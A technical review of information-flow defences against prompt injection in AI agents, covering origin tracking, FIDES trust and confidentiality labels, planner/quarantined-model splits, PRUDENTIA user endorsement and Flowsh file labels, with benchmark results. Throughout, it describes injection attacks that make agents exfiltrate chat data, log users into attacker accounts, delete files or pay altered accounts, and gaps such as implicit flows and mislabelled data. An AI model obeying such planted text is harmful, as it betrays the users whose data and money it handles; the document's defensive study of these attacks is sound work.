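| External network to chat context | INJECTION | Summarising a public article | A PDF made the agent recommend a company that doesn't exist |
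| Browsing origin to chat context, and on to the model's servers | CTX_IN | Finding a delivery date in the user's account | A malicious page made the agent fetch the user's name from a site they were logged in to |
| Chat context to browsing origin | REV_CTX_IN | Posting a reply that the user dictated | A malicious page made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account |
| Chat context to external network | CTX_OUT | Looking up a word from the conversation | Outside text made the agent send details from the chat to an attacker's server |

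A browser that banned all four directions would have no useful agent, so the rule has to depend on what the agent has already read. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy. The browser would list the origin of every page and file that enters the chat, and the list would determine which web requests the agent may make:

- With no origins on the list, it may contact any site. For example, it can open a page that the user has just asked for.
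- With one origin, it may contact only that site. After reading a page on the bank's site, it can open another page there.
- With several origins, it may not contact any site. After reading the bank's page and a forum post, it can't send anything to either.

This is taint tracking with a set of origins as the label, and the browser can enforce it without understanding any of the text. It would stop the theft of the user's name in the table, because the chat would contain content from both the malicious page and the site that held the name. It would also block legitimate tasks, such as comparing prices at two shops and then ordering from the cheaper one. Trail of Bits regards the proposal as a long-term direction that needs more research.

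The rule is also too permissive because it treats everyone who writes on a site as the same source. In another of the company's attacks, a direct message on Instagram made the agent collect the user's contact names or parts of other messages. Trail of Bits notes that the data could leave through Instagram's own chat. The rule would allow this because only one origin would be on the list.

RedTeamCUA's attacks show another gap. If the browser counted a local file as a separate origin, the rule would block an agent that read a forum post, opened a private file and tried to post the file's contents. It might miss an agent that uploaded the file without reading it, as Cowork may have done with the loan estimate. It also wouldn't stop a forum post from making the agent delete the file, because deleting a local file doesn't require a web request. An agent that can act on the local machine needs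 the same list of origins checked before it deletes a file or runs a command.

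## FIDES: blocking actions by the labels on data

An agent that can act on the user's computer needs a check before every deletion, payment or command. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, adds this check to the agent loop. Its basic form would have stopped the agent from moving Thursday's meeting. The full design can let many such tasks go ahead by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

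### From a tool's result to the next tool call

Each tool attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to the data it returns, either to the whole result or to separate fields. For example, an email tool might label the timestamp T (trusted), since the user's mail server generated it, and label the subject and body U (untrusted).

When the model asks for a tool, the program around the model labels the request, and every argument the model wrote, with the join of all the labels in the context. Before running the tool, the program compares these labels with the tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

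If the call goes ahead, FIDES gives its result the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. It gives the same label to any data the tool changes.

### The two policies

A consequential action is one that could do harm if an outsider controlled it, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. FIDES's consequential-action policy permits such a call only if the agent chose it in a trusted context and all its arguments are trusted. If c is the label of the context and a₁ to aₙ are the labels of the arguments, the condition is:

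c ⊔ a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ = T

A single U anywhere therefore blocks the call.

The confidentiality policy covers tools that send data. If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people permitted to read it, every recipient must be a permitted reader:

R ⊆ S

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about putting these ideas into products, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written too. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are:

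{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the set, so the program won't send him the reply unless Alex approves it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, his name would be in both sets and the reply could go out automatically.

The confidentiality policy limits how much an attacker can steal, but it doesn't prevent injection. A stranger could still make the agent delete something or send a misleading message that contains no secrets. The consequential-action policy, used alone, allows the agent to send private data whenever the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent.

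Designers can combine the two policies differently for each tool. In the tests described below, sending an email had to satisfy at least one of them, while adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. Deleting an email, rescheduling an event and transferring money required a trusted context.

Unlike the general version, the tested consequential-action policy checked the context but not the labels on the arguments, which let more tasks through. The tested confidentiality policy was stricter than the general one because it blocked any message containing an untrusted link. A link can send private data to an outside server when someone opens it.

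### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Under these policies, an agent with a single context can do very little after it opens one email. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program between them stores untrusted text in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

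To summarise an email, the planner has the program fetch it into one variable, run the quarantined model to write a summary into another, and display the summary. The planner doesn't read the email, or the summary either, because a malicious email could get the quarantined model to repeat an instruction in the summary. Willison allowed the planner to read answers that a program can verify, such as one category from a fixed set.

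He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection.

FIDES uses labels to decide what to hide from the planner. It puts a field into a variable only if showing the field would make the context's label more restrictive. In a trusted context, the planner sees an email's trusted timestamp but gets variable names in place of the subject and body. The tested version hid fields based only on integrity labels and relied on the confidentiality policy to protect secrets.

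The planner can use a variable's name as an argument, and the program fills in the contents just before it runs the tool. This separates two labels that a basic agent would merge. If the user asks the agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague, the decision to send and the recipient's address are both T, while the message is U. A policy can require T for the decision and the address but accept U for the message.

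Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. If it opens the variable, the full text enters its context, and the context becomes U. Instead, it can ask the quarantined model a question whose answer must take a restricted form, and open only the answer. The program enforces this form while the quarantined model writes by blocking any token that would break it.

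FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, in order of how much information it can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a short list ⊑ free text

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A policy can allow an untrusted yes/no answer where it would block untrusted free text, because one bit is too little to encode an instruction.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes the same idea a fixed rule. Its quarantined agent may pass certain restricted data types to the privileged agent, but never free text. FIDES is more permissive because its planner may open free text, though doing so taints the planner's context.

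### Creating a calendar event from an email

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to read the three newest emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A basic agent would read the emails into its context, which would then be labeled U, so the consequential-action policy would block the event. FIDES can do the task in five steps.

| Step | Label on the planner's context | Label on the result | What the planner learns |
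|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch three emails | T | U, free text | The names of the variables |
| Ask the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting | T | U, yes/no | The name of a variable |
| Open the answer | T before, U (yes/no) after | U, yes/no | "Yes" |
| Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | U (yes/no) | U, event details | The name of a variable |
| Create the event from those details | U (yes/no) | U | That the event exists |

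When the planner opens the answer, the untrusted bit enters the context. The agent then no longer meets the strict policy, which requires T, so the program would block it from creating the event. FIDES completes the task only if its designer has chosen a looser policy that allows a context whose only untrusted content is a yes/no answer. That policy must also allow untrusted arguments, because the date, time and participants all come from the email.

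A malicious sender can still make the answer "yes" and create a pointless event, or make it "no" and suppress a real one. The program wouldn't detect the suppression, because a "no" produces no call for it to check. The sender can also supply a false time. But the email can't make the planner delete a file or forward a password, because the planner never reads it.

A planner that asks one yes/no question about each of 20 emails receives up to 20 bits in total, enough to distinguish about a million cases. This is still far safer than free text, because the planner decides in advance what each answer means. But a policy that allows one-bit answers should also limit how many the agent can collect.

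The agent could use the same method to move Thursday's meeting in the Downloads example. The agenda would go into a variable, and the quarantined model would extract the new time. It would also compare the request with Thursday's events and return the identifier of the matching one, again in a variable. The planner would then reschedule that event without reading the agenda or any event titles. The planner's context would still be T, so the call would pass the policy from the tests.

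Hiding the text also solves the problem with the bank statement, whose label kept the agent from notifying the meeting's attendees. If the statement stays in a variable that the call doesn't use, it doesn't affect the notification. However, a stranger's invitation with a similar title could still lead the quarantined model to pick the wrong meeting.

All this depends on tools that return data in separate fields, but a screenshot is one image with one label. If FIDES hid the screenshot, the planner couldn't see where to click. If the planner opened it, the context would be labeled U for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore suits agents that work through software tools much better than those that work from the screen.

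### The AgentDojo test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are goals an attacker pursues by planting text in the data the agent reads. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. Ordinary code then checks the environment's final state to determine whether each task was completed. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

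Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, up from 27 injection tasks in the benchmark's first version. Their attacker knew which tools the agent had. They ran each configuration five times, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so the FIDES evaluation added its own. It marked a field as untrusted throughout an environment if at least one injection task placed an attack in it. If any attack arrived in the body of an email, for example, every email body was marked untrusted. This gives FIDES an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice, because no attack in the test could arrive through a field marked trusted.

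| Agent with GPT-4o | Successful injections without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Variables that the planner can't open | 0 | 0 |

Hiding text thus prevented most attacks before any policy applied. The 21 that remained were possible because the planner could open a variable and then continue without restriction. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools needed for the user's request before the agent starts, did about as well, with 20 successful injections. Unlike the policy checks, though, it can't stop an attack that uses one of the permitted tools.

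AgentDojo itself counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues reported zeros after reviewing all the successes by hand and excluding some. Some exclusions are fair, because the agent tried a harmful call but the policy blocked it. Others are more debatable, because the attack did something the policies allow, such as adding an event with no guests to the user's calendar or changing only the text of the agent's reply. In one injection task, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular destination, and a user misled in this way would probably call the attack successful.

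Agents completed far fewer tasks under the policies. This table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
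| FIDES, with checks, using o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

All rows except the last are for GPT-4o. When environments are weighted by their number of tasks, the basic agent completed about 82% of tasks without checks and 41% with them, while FIDES completed 52% with checks. FIDES therefore recovered only about a quarter of the drop caused by the checks. Costa and colleagues describe its overall loss as "modest", which seems to understate the loss for GPT-4o.

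The exception is travel, where the basic agent with checks did better than FIDES. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they don't leak data, so the checks rarely blocked the basic agent. FIDES failed tasks there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, raised FIDES's result in travel from 41% to 68%.

A better model can remove only part of the loss. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the choice of actions depends on what the agent reads. "Send my three newest emails to a colleague" takes the same steps whatever the emails contain, so FIDES can do it without opening them. "Do what this email asks" is a dependent task, because the agent can't plan it without knowing the contents. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are dependent. If FIDES completed every task except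 these, it would reach about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, very close to what it achieved with o1. There was much more room for improvement in the workspace tasks, of which only 5% are dependent.

The tested version also left out the restricted answers, because most of AgentDojo's tasks didn't need them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the one-bit method works. Microsoft's post still lists that method as future work for the product versions.

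### Later tests of the same policies

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original FIDES paper, reports results for FIDES with newer models. With GPT-5, FIDES completed 57.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person to approve anything, compared with 43.4% for the basic agent with checks. When a person could approve any number of blocked calls, FIDES completed 78.9%.

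Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual comparison with an agent that has no checks. Many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action, and an agent that had to ask completed only 35.1% of the tasks without help. Labels reduce interruptions compared with that agent. This comparison is fair for products that ask each time, but less so for the growing number that let the agent work alone.

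A separate team, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), found a larger drop in completed tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, they present FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions against written rules, and apply FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent. Successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 1.5%, but completed tasks fell from 79.0% to 32.2%. This is closer to the result for the basic agent with checks than to the result for FIDES, whose advantage comes from the variables.

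Palumbo and colleagues then tried a policy that checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent completed 57.3% of the tasks, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. Much of the over-tainting therefore came from applying one label to the whole context. However, their policy requires someone to write more detailed rules for each kind of action, and to write them correctly.

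AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for using simple tasks and for rarely including third-party instructions that an agent ought to follow. It tested ten defences on 60 tasks that are more open-ended and found that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Helpful third-party instructions are especially difficult for FIDES, because a trustworthy colleague's instructions and a stranger's may both have the label U.

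### Files the agent must obey, and details it gets wrong

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. The planner had to open the file to learn which action to take, and this changed the context's label to U. The policy then blocked the action, as designed. The user may have wanted the agent to follow the file, but FIDES gives users no way to indicate this, so PRUDENTIA lets them vouch for the data.

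When the planner doesn't need to open the file, it passes along the quarantined model's output without reading it. The quarantined model is as easy to mislead as any other, so a malicious email can make it write a false summary or leave out an important message. If the application displays the label U, the user can still see that someone else influenced the text.

Wrong arguments can do more harm than a wrong summary, because they can lose the user money. The policy tested for bank transfers checked the context's label but ignored the arguments' labels. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill on which someone has altered the account number, the quarantined model could extract the false number and the transfer would go through. The context would still be labeled T (trusted), because the user did ask for a payment. A policy that required trusted arguments would stop the fraud, but it would also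 stop the agent from paying any bill that arrived from outside.

The payee's account number is an argument that needs a separate rule. A program could accept an untrusted amount below some limit but require the account number to match one the user has paid before. FIDES can express such rules because it labels each argument separately. The tests used more general policies, so they don't measure how well such rules would work.

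### Influence that the labels miss

Untrusted data can also influence the planner without appearing in its context, which is called an implicit flow. In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner gets each channel's messages as a list of variables, which it can count but not read. It picks the channel with the shortest list and adds Alice, and its context stays marked T throughout. Anyone who can post in Slack could change the counts and so influence which channel Alice joins, even though the text of the messages is hidden from the planner.

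A banking task gave a similar result. The user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the amounts and dates had the label T because no injection task used them. The agent judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues regard this as correct under the policy, because the context was trusted. But someone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so outside the benchmark the sender might be able to trigger the change.

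Flows of this kind partly explain why FIDES scored much lower than a system called NeuroTaint in a later test, 0.522 against 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported the test in *Ghost in the Agent*, and they built both NeuroTaint and the benchmark used, TaintBench.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

FIDES's formal guarantee is limited in the same way. Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows of secrets but permits implicit ones.

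Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that differ only in their secrets. An outsider who sees just the public parts can't tell them apart, which is written d₁ ≈ d₂. Suppose that the agent, starting from d₁, takes a series of steps that changes the data by a function g. Explicit secrecy requires that those same steps would have left the public parts identical if the secrets had been different:

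g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

It doesn't ask whether the agent would have taken those steps if it had started from d₂. A stronger property, non-interference, does. If the agent takes steps g₁ from d₁ and steps g₂ from d₂, non-interference requires:

g₁(d₁) ≈ g₂(d₂)

Denning and Denning's line of code, which makes y equal to x without copying it, shows the difference between explicit secrecy and non-interference. If x is secret and y is public, the program satisfies explicit secrecy because it writes only fixed values into y, whichever path it takes. But anyone who reads y learns x, which violates non-interference.

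An agent can leak information in the same way. Suppose it reads a letter about the user's health and then opens the website of either a heart clinic or a skin clinic, depending on what the letter says. Someone who can see which site the agent visited can guess what the letter was about, even though no words from it left the computer.

FIDES catches some leaks of this kind. Once the planner has read the letter, everything it writes inherits the letter's permitted readers, so the confidentiality policy would block sending even a fixed phrase to anyone else. Information can still leak through actions that have no policy, which might include opening a public page, and through the order and timing of the agent's calls.

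Costa and colleagues rejected non-interference because it would make the agent nearly useless. To guarantee it, the program would essentially have to forbid every tool that might write to a public place once the agent had used one that might read a secret. An assistant that had looked at the user's private calendar couldn't then post in a public channel, even about something unrelated. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, enforce only explicit secrecy for similar reasons.

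That seems a sensible compromise for secrets, since a choice between a few actions usually reveals little. It is less reassuring for integrity, because a single bit of influence can do serious harm if it triggers a password change or a large payment.

### Who sets the first labels

Every guarantee so far depends on the data being labeled correctly when it enters the agent. If a tool labels a stranger's text as trusted (T), the planner reads it in full and the policies treat the resulting actions as trusted.

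This became a practical question when Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 20, 2026), the feature treated data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label the email tool would have had no protection from malicious emails. Microsoft asked in the post whether a stricter default would be better, and its documentation now gives untrusted and public as the default for unlabelled tools.

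The new default is safe for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the program will treat their contents as public, and the confidentiality policy will let the agent send them to anyone. Marking unlabelled data as private would avoid this, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

Even a deliberate label can be wrong. Microsoft worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to add labels to the tools that agents use to read its repositories. These tools mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Developers can then let an agent work freely on their own company's code. But a private repository can contain a customer's bug report, a file copied from the internet or text that another agent wrote, and the tools would label all of them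 trusted.

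## PRUDENTIA: asking the user to vouch for a file or list

A user might tell an agent to carry out the tasks in a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The list is untrusted (U) because the colleague wrote it. FIDES would block the resulting actions because its planner has to open the list to identify them. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES and published in February 2026, lets the agent ask the user to vouch for the list.

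Agents often need to follow instructions from third parties. *AgentDyn* gives the example of a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, and argues that most instructions in third-party content are similarly harmless. By its count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to plan as it goes, so a defence can do well on that benchmark without handling such cases.

### Planning before opening untrusted data

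The planner in FIDES doesn't know which policies the program will enforce. It may open an email it didn't need to read and then find that it can't finish the task. PRUDENTIA leaves the label checks as they are but changes what the planner knows and can ask for:

- Each tool's description states its policy, and the planner keeps track of the label on its own context. It can therefore take the consequential actions it already knows about before it opens anything untrusted.
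- Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why the quarantined model can't do the job and which actions it expects to take afterwards.
- When it opens a variable, the planner can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the program changes the data's label to T (trusted), so the context stays T.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the benefit of endorsement with a list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the planner opens the list without endorsement, the user has to approve the ten actions separately, whereas if the user endorses the list, the agent can carry out all ten after a single question.

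Endorsement requires fewer interventions than approvals only when more than one consequential action will follow, because the user endorses the data once but must approve each action separately. The planner is instructed to ask for endorsement only when it expects more than one such action. If it expects exactly one, it opens the data without endorsement and lets the user approve the action, which is sensible because an approval permits less.

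In one sample run, a user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner predicts no consequential actions, so it opens the appointments and an email without endorsement and finishes with no interventions. This follows the policy, but the answer contains a link from a context labelled U. Text an outsider wrote in an appointment could have made the planner substitute a false link, and the user might have typed a password into the wrong site.

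### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent depends on its user in two ways. The first, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completed. The second, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that it completed with at most k interventions each. If vᵢ is the number of interventions on task i and n is the number of tasks:

load = sum of vᵢ over the completed tasks
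TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Say an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fourth after 5. Its load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%.

The load can be misleading on its own, because an agent that fails most of its difficult tasks will have a low load. Neither measure accounts for how much work an intervention requires, so endorsing a forty-page file counts the same as approving a one-line calendar change.

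No people took part in the tests. The researchers counted the points at which the agent would have needed a person, and assumed that this person would agree to its requests but stop any action caused by an attack. The results therefore show how often PRUDENTIA would ask for a person's input, but the tests did not measure how well people would respond.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives averages over five runs without attacks. The basic agent asks the user to approve every consequential action.

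| Model | Basic: completed with no intervention | FIDES: same | PRUDENTIA: same | Basic: total interventions | FIDES: same | PRUDENTIA: same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA beat FIDES on both measures with the three models that reason before they answer, and the gap was widest with GPT-5. It did worse than FIDES on both with GPT-4o, which does not reason first. The method requires the planner to predict the consequences of opening each variable, so it depends on the planner's skill. Newer models may well gain more from it than these did.

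Each endorsement counts as an intervention, so tasks completed with no intervention involve no endorsements. PRUDENTIA's lead over FIDES on those tasks therefore comes from better planning, mostly from leaving variables closed when the task doesn't require opening them. Endorsement affects the number of interventions, and PRUDENTIA needed up to 2.5 times fewer on tasks where the choice of actions depends on untrusted data.

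With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 79.5% of tasks with at most one intervention each, and 80.0% with no limit on interventions. It needed a person to intervene about once in every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needed approval about three times in every four.

PRUDENTIA's extra planning made it cost roughly twice as much per task as FIDES with GPT-4o, though still under seven cents. Kolluri and colleagues used WASP, a browser test, as their second benchmark. They did not use AgentDyn, which would be a harder test because each of its 60 tasks includes an outsider's instruction that the agent needs to follow.

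### Results on WASP

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, tested web agents on private copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker can write posts, issues (reports about a project) and comments, but can't change the page's layout or create pop-ups. There are 12 attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project, and 9 on the forum, such as changing the user's email address. The benchmark pairs each goal with two simple user tasks and delivers each attack in two ways:

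GitLab: 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 cases
forum: 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 cases

In the original 2025 tests, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the model, but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

To run PRUDENTIA on WASP, Kolluri and colleagues labelled each part of the page's accessibility tree. They labelled posts and issue descriptions U, and the program replaced them with variables. Buttons, text boxes and other controls supplied by the site got the label T. Clicking, typing and opening an address required a trusted context, but scrolling and hovering didn't.

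No attack on PRUDENTIA succeeded with any of the four models tested, and PRUDENTIA needed no interventions. Attacks on the basic agent succeeded in 15 to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36 to 61% of the forum cases, counting any diversion from the user's task as a success. The basic agent needed between one and four approvals per task on average, because even a click required one.

PRUDENTIA could avoid interventions because the user tasks never required it to read a post. To leave a comment saying "we had similar experience", the agent needs the wording, which is in the user's request, and the location of the comment box, which is a trusted control. The planner can finish the task without reading the post, which stays in its variable. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES performs about as well on WASP for the same reason. The result is good evidence for hiding text that the agent doesn't need,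 but it doesn't test endorsement.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made the GitLab task harder by requiring the agent to post one comment if the issue mentioned critical data loss and a different one if it didn't. They also strengthened the attacks, because the original ones no longer worked on recent models. Their system hides outsiders' text and, like FIDES, lets the planner ask yes/no questions about it. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4 and never against the agent using their system. An attacker could still falsify the answer and so choose which comment the agent posts.

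These results depend on correct labels. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately labelled the issue description as trusted, the success rate rose from 0 to 6%. PRUDENTIA's labels on WASP may have had a smaller error of this kind. In the paper's example of a labelled page, a link supplied by the forum is marked trusted, but its address contains words from the title the poster chose.

### What a person can check before endorsing

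A user can read a ten-item list from a colleague in a minute and notice an item that doesn't belong. A long file is much harder to check, and people often give one to an agent because they don't want to read it. If a user vouches for a file without reading it, that may only show that they trust the sender, who may have copied part of the file from someone else.

Even a careful reader can't check hidden text, such as the sixth problem in the algebra quiz. PRUDENTIA's planner opens the original data, so an endorsement request would have to show the user exactly the text that the model will receive. An ordinary document preview wouldn't be enough, nor would a summary by the quarantined model, since the document could have influenced the summary.

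*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies of older security prompts, from 2010 to 2013, which found that few users read or understand permission screens when they install software, and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought. How well a warning works depends strongly on its design. With agents, a person also may not be able to judge an action from the action alone. A request to approve "create event, 15:00" doesn't show whose text suggested it. An endorsement request can show the text, but not which actions the agent will take after reading it.

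Repetition makes people less careful, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

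The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Reports from users support the same conclusion, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

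A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. An agent that used past answers to decide which senders to endorse automatically might therefore endorse some that the user had approved without paying attention.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

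If the list contains one malicious item, only one of the ten approval prompts will show it, so the user has only one chance to catch the attack. At the testers' rate, the user would catch it 13.6% of the time. A single endorsement is safer in this case if the user is more likely than that to spot the item while reading the whole list.

Approvals do better when there are several malicious items. If there are three and the user judges each independently, the chance of catching at least one is:

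1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 35%

To match this, the user would have to notice something wrong in the list more than a third of the time. Real judgements aren't independent, and a person who has already approved nine items may barely look at the tenth.

People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern how to do the work, not security, but they suggest that people will read an occasional request if they care about its subject. A request to endorse a short list is more like a plan than a shell command.

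Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the problem of fatigue but say that label checks reduce it by asking the user only when an action would break a policy. GPT-5 needed one intervention in eleven tasks, which supports this, although nobody in the study had to answer a request. They also point out that an attacker can't get around the request, because the program uses the labels to determine when a person must intervene. The planner only chooses between endorsement and approval.

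An attacker might still influence what the request displays. The researchers suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change, but leave the design to future work. Microsoft has since added an experimental version of the label checks to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which shows a dialog when an action breaks a policy. Microsoft's post still lists PRUDENTIA's policy-aware planning as a future step.

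### How much one "yes" permits

Endorsement changes the label on everything in the variable, so a user who endorses a list after noticing ten tasks also endorses an eleventh they overlooked. The agent can then delete files or transfer money based on that item without asking again. If the item refers to another document, that document keeps its own label, and the agent would need a second endorsement to follow it.

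The change can also weaken the protection of secrets. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users make private data public in advance, because whether to share something depends on the situation. But once the user endorses the list, the context stays trusted (T), and the tested policy then lets the agent email anyone. An item the user overlooked in the list could make the agent email their bank statement to a stranger. The policy would prevent this if it also required every recipient of a private file to be a permitted reader.

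*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, treats endorsement as the one operation that relaxes its integrity guarantee, and proposes "robust" and "bounded" versions with tighter limits. Nikolić and colleagues instead narrow the endorsement to a single answer. When their planner needs free text, the user sees the planner's question, the hidden content and the quarantined model's answer, and can approve, edit or reject that answer. The rest of the page stays hidden. Only 4 of the 41 GitLab task types they tested needed this, for example to give a contributor's full name.

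A short answer isn't enough for a to-do list, but the user could approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents, such as the coding agent Devin, that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. PRUDENTIA could read the list without endorsement and show the user the ten proposed actions, with every recipient, amount and file name. If the user approved them together, the program would run only those actions. The context would keep the label U, so an eleventh action would need its own approval.

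The program would have to enforce the approved plan exactly, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. The method also wouldn't suit a list with an item such as "book whichever hotel replies first", because the agent can't name the hotel in advance. The user would have to approve that booking separately.

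## Flowsh and Agent-Warden: labels kept by the file system and the kernel

FIDES and PRUDENTIA keep their labels in the memory of the program that runs the agent, so a file the agent saves loses its label when the session ends. Cai and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one session stored a financial forecast and a later session copied it into a report. FIDES did not detect the connection because it had no record of the first session.

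Flowsh and Agent-Warden, both from 2026, attach labels to the files themselves. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores its labels on disk and uses them to block actions. Agent-Warden keeps simpler labels in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and uses them to record which programs and files an agent has influenced.

### How Flowsh labels what a command writes

Flowsh is a shell, a program that runs text commands such as "search this folder". A shell is harder to label than an email tool, because one command can start other programs, and those programs can open files that the command never mentions. Flowsh therefore works out a command's label while the command runs:

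1. It starts with the label on the agent's context, joined with the labels of any hidden variables in the command.
2. It runs the command in a sandbox. A monitor in the kernel reports every file the command opens, and a proxy handles all its network traffic.
3. It joins the labels of those files and websites into a single label for the whole command.
4. Before the proxy forwards a network request, Flowsh checks the label so far against the policy. It holds back a request that breaks the policy, since nobody can recall data once a server has received it. The agent can then ask the user to approve a second attempt.
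5. File changes wait in a temporary layer until the command ends. If they comply with the policy, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise the user accepts or rejects all of the command's changes together.

The label of a command c is therefore:

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(variables) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

Every new file the command writes and all the text it prints get this label. An existing file it writes to gets the join of its old label and this one.

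Flowsh stores the label in the file's extended attributes, which are small named pieces of data that the file system keeps alongside the contents. On Linux these belong to the inode, the file system's record of the file, rather than to the file's name, so the label survives a restart or a simple rename. A command can't relabel its own output, because Flowsh replaces any label the command writes with its own.

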